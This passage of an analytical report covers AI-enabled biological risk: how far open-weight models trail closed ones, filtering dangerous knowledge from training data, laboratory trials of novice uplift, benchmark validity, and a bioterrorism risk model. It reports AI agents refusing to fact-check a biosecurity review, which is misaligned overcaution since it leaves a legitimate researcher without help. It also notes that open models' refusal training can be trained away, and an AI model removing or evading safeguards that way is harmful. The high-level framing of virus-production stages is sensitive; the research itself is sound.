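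OpenAI concluded that even the modified model fell short of the company's "High" level of biological risk. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the tests. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Comparing a release with other open-weight models is a reasonable way to judge it, but small increases can add up over many releases. Wallace and colleagues also compared their modified model with unmodified rivals, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those rivals. Correcting for this makes the release of gpt-oss look less important and the open-weight models of 2025 as a group look more capable.

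### How far behind they are

With so few biology results, forecasters have to rely on general estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in its earlier estimate. *Five Things* cautions that the four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) measures how far individual open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a general index. For each one, he counts the time between the first publicly available closed model to score as high and the release of its weights. Several major releases were roughly two to six months behind.

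The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it had reached 93 days by December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Dborin had picked December 3 in a blog post, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*.

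The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking than Epoch AI's general figure. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out. But Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2% on an official British and American test of cyberattack ability, while leading US models averaged 76.2%.

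The lag in biology could be longer or shorter than the general figure. SecureBio restricts access to its tests, which suggests using the longer lag for private benchmarks. But gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on those tests less than four months after o3's release, even though o3 is more than six points ahead on Epoch AI's general index. OpenAI's extra biology training may explain part of that. A range of four to ten months seems reasonable until someone publishes newer results.

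All these figures assume that capable companies keep publishing weights. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that one of the main Chinese developers, Alibaba, may be moving towards closed releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major US lab returned to open weights that summer, and that Washington debated a ban but decided against it. If the leading developers stopped publishing weights, the lag could grow to years.

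### One milestone, two dates

Adding four or ten months to SecureBio's results for closed models gives a rough range for when open-weight models might match them.

| Closed model and VCT score | Closed milestone | Open-weight date with a four-month lag | Open-weight date with a ten-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 43.8% | April 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, 52.0% | April 2026 | August 2026 | February 2027 |
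| GPT-6 Astra, 57.8% | September 2026 | January 2027 | July 2027 |

The lag between closed and open-weight models can determine how a question with a deadline resolves. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a closed model will reach some milestone during 2027 and considers every month equally likely. The chance that an open-weight model also reaches it by the end of the year is two in three if the lag is four months, but one in six if the lag is ten months.

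Whether a model is open or restricted also affects the risk estimate. In the 2025 survey, an expert who pictured a model that anyone could download may have given a higher figure than one who pictured a closed model with good safeguards. If o3's result met the survey's VCT condition, it did so in April 2025, but an estimate that assumed open weights should not have applied until an open-weight model caught up. Even with the ten-month lag, that would have happened just before the survey's deadline in early 2026.

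A question writer can avoid the confusion by asking about each kind of access separately. Epoch AI's database already labels models as unreleased, available through a developer's service, or open-weight, so the writer could use its labels to settle which kind applies. The release date can still be ambiguous, because a company may sell access before it publishes the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was a closed model for its first twelve days.

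### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

A developer of an open-weight model cannot filter what users ask or ban those who misuse it. Training the model to refuse helps little, because others can train it to comply. The most direct alternative is to stop the model from learning dangerous material.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats. One version of their filter removed every document containing at least two such terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a second AI model to identify those harmless enough to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

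The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology knowledge related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on subjects outside biology did not noticeably decline.

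The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text. The models resisted this training, withstanding more than ten times as much of it as models with earlier safeguards had. This is an advantage for open-weight models because developers can't recall the weights after releasing them.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone provided it along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues argue that AI adds little when this information comes from a web search, because a person could do the same search. They may be underestimating the risk, because a filtered model with a search tool might still combine scattered fragments that a person would struggle to piece together. Adding other safeguards to the filtered models helped, but no combination withstood every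 attack.

The study also tested factual knowledge rather than troubleshooting. A filtered model might answer a question about an obscure fact about a virus incorrectly but still identify why an experiment had failed.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data much more lightly, removing some hazardous material and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss scored similarly on biology tests to o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been halved. Either the cuts were too small to matter or the model learned enough from what was left.

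Filtering may be even harder for specialised models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such models after filtering, and that people can recover it.

### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot took a similar approach to hacking, removing cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company also trained a version without these cuts, which allows a comparison. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

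| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained about 57 points over K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or a sixth. The model failed twice as many tasks as it otherwise would have, but it was still far better at hacking than K3.

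One likely reason is that finding a software flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a model that learns to program well also learns a good deal about hacking. The cuts may also have left in place what K3 had already learned, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. In biology, a model might similarly learn to troubleshoot dangerous experiments from harmless ones. But facts about particular viruses are harder to work out from general knowledge, so filtering may work better for those facts than it did for hacking.

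Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own account it succeeded, since the uncut version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight model and the released version did not. A milestone set at 80% would not have distinguished the two versions, because both would have passed it.

### Does only the open-weight date matter?

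Some people think the risk really begins when an open-weight model reaches the milestone. Until then, developers can watch for misuse and improve their safeguards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* raises the concern that people can afterwards use and adapt the model in private, beyond the reach of regulators. The safeguards package in the 2025 survey likewise required the most advanced models to be closed.

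A rough calculation supports this view when the lag is short. Suppose an open-weight model that matches the best virologists adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic, the full rise in the 2025 survey, and that safeguards on closed models prevent half of that. With a four-month lag, the four months when only closed models have this ability add 0.2 points, and the remaining 20 months of the first two years add 2 points. If safeguards prevented nine tenths of the added risk, the first four months would add only 0.04 points.

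With a ten-month lag and safeguards that prevent half the risk, the closed period adds 0.5 points and the next 14 months add 1.4. The closed date then matters much more. It would matter most if developers filtered their open-weight models so well that none ever reached the milestone, because misuse of closed models would be the main remaining danger.

The calculation also leaves out improvements in closed models. Someone who can get past their safeguards will usually have better help than an open-weight model offers. Axios reports a related argument that the most advanced models are much more likely to help create something new. That advantage matters more for a skilled group trying to design a novel pathogen than for a novice who needs help with a standard technique.

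The date a closed model reaches a milestone is useful even to people who think only open-weight models matter, because it gives them warning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously. The institute warns that this leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder. In biology, a government that waited for an open-weight model to match virologists before requiring DNA companies to screen their orders would probably have waited too long.

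Open weights also have benefits that are easy to overlook in a risk forecast. Moonshot argues that they help more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Mozilla's examples include farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Open weights also help safety research, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that other researchers could study what removing the data had changed.

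The argument that open weights help defenders is weaker in biology than in software. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw and send the fix to every customer within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months or longer to develop and distribute. But many of the benefits of open weights do not require a model that can troubleshoot work on dangerous viruses. A developer could filter out that knowledge and still publish a model that recognises a diseased cassava leaf.

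## Whether test scores predict success in the laboratory

A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) matters for biological risk mainly if people who use the model get further in a laboratory. When OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists in April 2025, the few public studies of AI in a real laboratory had involved about ten people at most.

### What the developers' tests left out

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI. Anthropic had just tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons, including biological ones. Ho and Berg wanted to know how well the tests supported such decisions.

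Benchmarks with automatically marked answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public ones were saturated, meaning they no longer separated better models from worse ones. The VCT was an exception, and Ho and Berg thought it much more informative than its two main rivals. One of these, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, often resembled a science quiz. The other, LAB-Bench, has troubleshooting questions made by adding errors to published protocols, so a real attacker could look up the correct version.

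A year later, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) again found that many benchmark tasks no longer provided useful information. But newer models were still improving on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. An average score could hide this improvement if most of the questions were easy.

Developers also disclosed little about their private tests. Anthropic had run a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant extra risk. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%. Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme, so outsiders could not tell what a score of 125% would mean. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified, but doubt that revealing the range would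 help an attacker. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

None of the tests properly covered the manual skill people acquire by doing experiments (somatic tacit knowledge) or the difficulty of getting access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Sceptics emphasise both obstacles. Despite these gaps, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. That is a sensible standard for a precaution, but a forecaster also needs to know how much the models actually help, because the size of the increase in risk depends on it.

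### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues measured what novices could do with the models, but only on computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, were each assigned to one of these conditions and usually did a single coding or design task.

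Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) slightly exaggerates the difference because it is an odds ratio. On the VCT, accuracy rose more than fivefold, from 5.1% to 27.7%, but that result comes from the group of ten. Some of the study's participants also had experience in testing language models or writing prompts for them, so ordinary novices might have gained less.

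The models usually scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. SecureBio had measured o3, one of the models the novices could use, at 43.8% on the VCT. If o3 would have scored the same in this study, novices with AI achieved a little under three fifths of the improvement on the VCT that they could have had by copying its answers.

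The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of its questions online.

Novices probably lost marks because they could not tell good advice from bad. When those with AI were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring works on a written test, where a wrong answer loses one mark, but in a laboratory a wrong answer might waste a week's work.

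AI did not help on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key published paper, and suspect that novices therefore didn't need AI to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence. If their explanation is right, some of AI's benefit on other tasks came from finding information rather than from expert judgement.

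Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. More recently, Turner, a University of Virginia data scientist who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, wrote a review of biosecurity tests in 2026 and asked AI agents to check its facts, but nearly every model refused at some point. Turner had to finish the checking by hand (Turner, 2026, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*).

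### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that they randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only.

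Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Both groups received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them any biology. They had to find their own methods and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models' safety filters were off. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks, which represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

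| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded. The success rate with AI divided by the rate without it (the risk ratio) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that interval gives a rate with AI between 1.6% and 17%, so the models could have been a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

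With so few successes, the result depends heavily on luck, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, so they thought 75 people per group would be enough. By a similar calculation, reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 350 people per group. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

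The trial rules out a very large effect. Four of the 77 people succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with a true success rate much above 13%, so these models did not enable even a quarter of novices to complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

The results for single tasks are slightly more favourable to AI. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but reached it among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). This is suggestive at best, because even if AI had no effect on any of the four tasks after the warm-up, there would be about a 10% chance of a result this strong on at least one of them.

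The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so one capable person can raise a group's figures at every step.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance that it helps at all at about 86%. I think this is the most useful single estimate of the effect, with some allowance for their choosing the method after the fact.

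The same few people tended to succeed across tasks. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only 2% to 3% of each group would have managed both. The actual figures were at least 5.2% and 6.6%, since everyone who completed the core tasks had done both. This matters because a real attacker might be unusually persistent or able, and the average novice's results are a poor guide to what such a person could do. Five people in the trial completed the core tasks without AI and with almost no experience.

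The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others, and nobody knows whether these differences cancel out. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire the materials themselves, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study between sessions, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

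*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, but experts had helped participants who were stuck.

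Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to reveal much, and recommended using one that hardly anyone can complete without AI. Active Site's core tasks met that standard, but with tasks that hard, almost everyone in both groups fails unless AI makes a dramatic difference.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands

Active Site's results for the separate tasks fit badly with the idea that tacit knowledge protects against misuse because a chatbot cannot teach manual skills. Some people took the overall result as confirmation of that idea. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone, and AI seemed to help most on this task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos may have replaced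 some of the mentoring.

Assembling DNA, by contrast, begins with planning that people can do on a computer. They must work out which pieces of DNA fit together and which method will join them. The AI group did slightly worse at this task than the internet group, even though a language model ought to be useful for the planning.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, investigated this with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, using the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many people in the AI group who had requested the right pieces of DNA had also requested wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had made the manual work look like the main obstacle, because 56 people in the group had requested the right pieces and only 12 had then assembled them correctly.

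| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a wrong choice before the manual work began. The models had often given incorrect advice about these choices. The success rate for the manual work was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56).

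If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even if the number of people with AI who completed all three core tasks had doubled, it would have been eight, compared with five without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

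Tacit knowledge still mattered, since seventeen people chose the right pieces and a suitable method and failed anyway. The reanalysis covers only the AI group, so it explains more about why so few of them succeeded and less about why they did no better than the internet group. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but the notebooks later showed that those requests could be misleading.

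The models' mistakes cast doubt on benchmarks as well as on the tacit-knowledge explanation. Several models had already matched or beaten experts on LAB-Bench's questions about combining pieces of DNA, and Active Site had used those scores to help choose its models. High scores on a test of nearly the same skill were therefore misleading. One likely reason is that experts write the benchmark questions and include the necessary details, while a novice may not know which details matter. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

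They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and they suggest that a new trial could show a larger benefit. This seems likely for the DNA task but is less clear for the whole sequence, because someone who gets past one obstacle may fail at the next.

SecureBio has also challenged the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Handling liquids and working cleanly take days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Following a long procedure and recognising common failures take weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which secondary school students acquire.

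Active Site's results support the first part of this argument. About four in five novices learned to measure small volumes accurately, and most learned to grow cells. The results offer less support for the idea that basic skills are enough, since at most 18% succeeded at any of the later tasks, although some of those tasks started later or required success at an earlier one. Jia and colleagues' examples of students are also weaker evidence for their case than they seem, because most students have teachers. An attacker working alone would be more like the participants in the trial.

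The VCT mostly tests skills at the difficult end of this range. A model that is excellent at diagnosing obscure failures may be of little use to a novice who has unknowingly chosen the wrong materials.

### Newer trials and newer models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model.

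The first finding is similar in size to the improvement on the VCT in Zhang and colleagues' study. But writing a feasible plan is only part of the work, and the people in Active Site's trial who assembled the right DNA on paper often failed in the laboratory. The second finding shows that novices with AI can succeed, but not that they succeeded because of AI, since many of Active Site's novices grew cells successfully without it.

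Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models and users improve. Writing for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting benchmark scores correctly. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench but more than the $0.4 million for the VCT. Righetti thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger problem than money. Speed is also a problem, since four new frontier models came out during the trial.

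Researchers have begun to write tests that look more like laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra, which scores 57.8% on the VCT, met 40.8% of the marking criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative might lose marks.

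The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely picked the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist might supply one without thinking about it, but a novice probably could not. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another test, made up of 100 routine tasks, because benchmarks built on figures from published papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary lab work.

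Automation could make the user's skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. If such laboratories become common, a trial in which novices do everything by hand will be a weaker guide to what a novice can achieve.

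### How well the VCT has predicted laboratory results

Zhang and colleagues' study and Active Site's trial used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so their results can be roughly compared. With AI, novices' VCT scores rose more than fivefold. If laboratory success had risen in the same proportion, about 36% of Active Site's AI group would have completed the core tasks. Only 5.2% did, and even the top of the 95% interval corresponds to 17%. The models helped novices much less in the laboratory than the VCT gains suggested, though they may have helped a little.

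This comparison covers a single generation of models, so it cannot show whether a higher-scoring model would help people more. Righetti notes that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there, so Active Site could give some people an older model and others a newer one. The trial would need many more participants, or an outcome that more of them achieve, such as growing cells.

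Turner's review, which draws on hundreds of papers, is mostly about the gap between benchmark scores and real-world risk. Until a trial with newer models narrows that gap, forecasters should not treat a VCT score as a measure of what novices can do, and should be just as careful about assuming that the 2025 result still holds.

VCT scores might better predict laboratory success for trained biologists. The test's questions use technical language and assume the reader can carry out the advice, which suits someone who already works in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Neither Active Site nor Los Alamos tested such people, but Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students.

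## How laboratory skill translates into an estimate of deaths

More people being able to make a virus would not necessarily lead to more attacks. Almost nobody with the skill wants to use it that way, and someone who does may lose patience, attract police attention, or release a virus that doesn't spread. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, put numbers on these steps in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. He asked how much the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise if a trial found that AI helped many more people make a virus.

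Righetti considered only attackers who act alone or in groups of up to five, without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. Such attackers are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI could make the biggest difference to them. An epidemic counts if a contagious pathogen causes more than 10,000 extra deaths within three years, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 survey. The estimates leave out accidents, state programmes, larger groups, and agents such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person, so the total biological risk from the same AI models would be higher.

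### The results that would count

The threshold combines a laboratory trial with a planning exercise. In the trial, 100 people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics would have three months and $100,000 to make an influenza virus. Some would have the latest AI models with refusals switched off, and the others would have only the internet and AI roughly as good as the best models of 2023. The success rate would have to be 10 percentage points higher in the first group, for example 11% rather than 1%.

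In the planning exercise, similar graduates would use AI to write an attack plan within two weeks. The US national security community would appoint a panel to score the plans out of nine, and the plans would need to average seven, or "satisfactory". In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

A score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) cannot meet either condition, so a forecaster who starts from the VCT must first guess what the trial would find. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, so those models probably did not reach the laboratory threshold.

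### Working through the numbers

Righetti estimates deaths by multiplying six factors, four of which differ between people with doctorates in laboratory biology, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. Where AI changes a factor, the table gives the value before and after.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
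| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Share of those who could also get materials and escape detection | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Resulting attacks per century | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.2 → 3.4 | 0.03 → 1.0 |

The other two factors are a 20% chance that an attack causes an epidemic and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does. Righetti based the death estimate on natural epidemics. For the 20%, he multiplied a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounded up.

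Today, 1% of the 20 million science graduates, or 200,000 people, could make the virus, and 26% of those, or 52,000, could also overcome the practical obstacles. If 0.03 per million of them tried each year, there would be one attack about every 640 years. With AI, 2.2 million graduates could make the virus, and 572,000 of those could also overcome the obstacles. They would be twice as likely to try, so there would be an attack about every 29 years.

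Adding the three groups and multiplying by 20% gives a yearly epidemic risk of 0.15% today and 1.1% with AI. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty in each factor and got 0.15% and 1.05%, which he rounds to 1.0%. Repeating the calculation from the summary table in his report gives different totals, partly because the table labels the third factor as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, while in the body of the report it is the share who succeed.

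Righetti's 90% interval for the risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% today and from 0.15% to 13% with AI. Both estimates depend on many of the same guesses, so if the risk today is near the top of its interval, the risk with AI probably is too. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures appear to be medians of the simulations, which would explain why they are lower than the table implies (0.15% of 2.5 million is almost 4,000). For a risk with a small chance of enormous harm, the average is usually a better guide than the median. If the simulated results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed shape that Righetti uses for many of the factors, the averages would be about four times as high, at around 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. Righetti concludes that the increase would justify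 targeted safeguards but not an overreaction, because other public health problems are also serious. Using the averages would strengthen the case for the safeguards.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% (90% interval 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%). The experts thought AI would raise the number of people able to carry out such an attack from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti estimated a rise from 89,000 to 981,000.

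The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, so their rough agreement with him is weak confirmation. Some reviewers' ranges for the same factor did not overlap. The 2025 survey's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is similar in size, but Righetti used other answers from that survey to set several of his factors, so it is not fully independent either.

### What drives the increase

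The biggest change is in graduates' laboratory skill, which rises elevenfold, but that alone would raise the yearly risk only from 0.15% to about 0.47%. The other two thirds of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also double the success rate of biology PhDs, help people without science degrees, and encourage more people to try. He thought these side effects were likely, but the trial would not measure them.

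The last assumption, his guess that intent to attack would double among people without biology PhDs, matters most. If AI improved everyone's skills as he expects but nobody became more willing to attack, the risk would reach 0.68%, so nearly half of the increase depends on this guess. The guess is reasonable, since people are more tempted by a plan that seems likely to work, but he offers no direct evidence for the size of the effect.

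The planning exercise, by contrast, does not change the calculation. The few graduates who could make a virus today are probably unusually capable and determined, which would also help them avoid getting caught. If AI enabled many more people to do the laboratory work, the typical attacker would be less capable. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly offset this, so he keeps the 26% unchanged.

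Attackers' patience may also limit the effect. Drawing on past terrorist plots and survey answers, Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the work doubles in length. Of those who put in a month, about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. By the survey's median estimates, 85% of graduates' current chance of success comes from those who would persist for at least six months. To help many more people succeed, AI would have to help them finish before most lose interest.

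This suggests that Righetti's scenario may overstate the effect of passing the trial. The trial would pay participants to succeed, and he adds its 10-percentage-point gain directly to the success rate of would-be attackers. If only the 32% who last three months benefited, the gain would be about three points. It would be larger if early success with AI kept more people going.

Expected deaths can also rise much faster than the chance of an epidemic. In another scenario, Righetti supposes that AI or other tools also help to identify a more dangerous virus. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because each epidemic would kill more people. A forecasting question limited to whether an epidemic will happen would miss most of that difference.

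### The factor with the least evidence

Righetti rates the evidence as strong for the number of people and the severity of epidemics, moderate for the practical obstacles, and weak for laboratory skill, intent, and the chance that an attack spreads. Trials like Active Site's can improve the estimate of skill. Intent is much harder to study because so few people have tried a similar attack.

Righetti used several methods to estimate how often graduates would attempt an attack with a contagious virus. Over 30 years, about two biological plots were by science graduates who might have chosen such a virus if they could have made one, which works out at 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Comparing such attacks with recorded plots to assassinate US presidents gives about 0.1. Survey answers ranged from 0.01 to 100, and Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question. He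 settled on 0.03, with a 90% interval from 0.003 to 0.3.

Public records may also miss most attempts. The US has had about eight known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Government agencies may have better information, but outsiders cannot check it.

If intent were ten times lower in every group, AI would raise the risk from about 0.015% to 0.11%; if it were ten times higher, AI would raise it from about 1.5% to 11%. In both cases, AI multiplies the risk by about seven. Forecasters who disagree greatly about the size of the risk can therefore still agree on how much a milestone multiplies it, if they agree on how much AI would change people's skills and intentions.

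### The sceptical case

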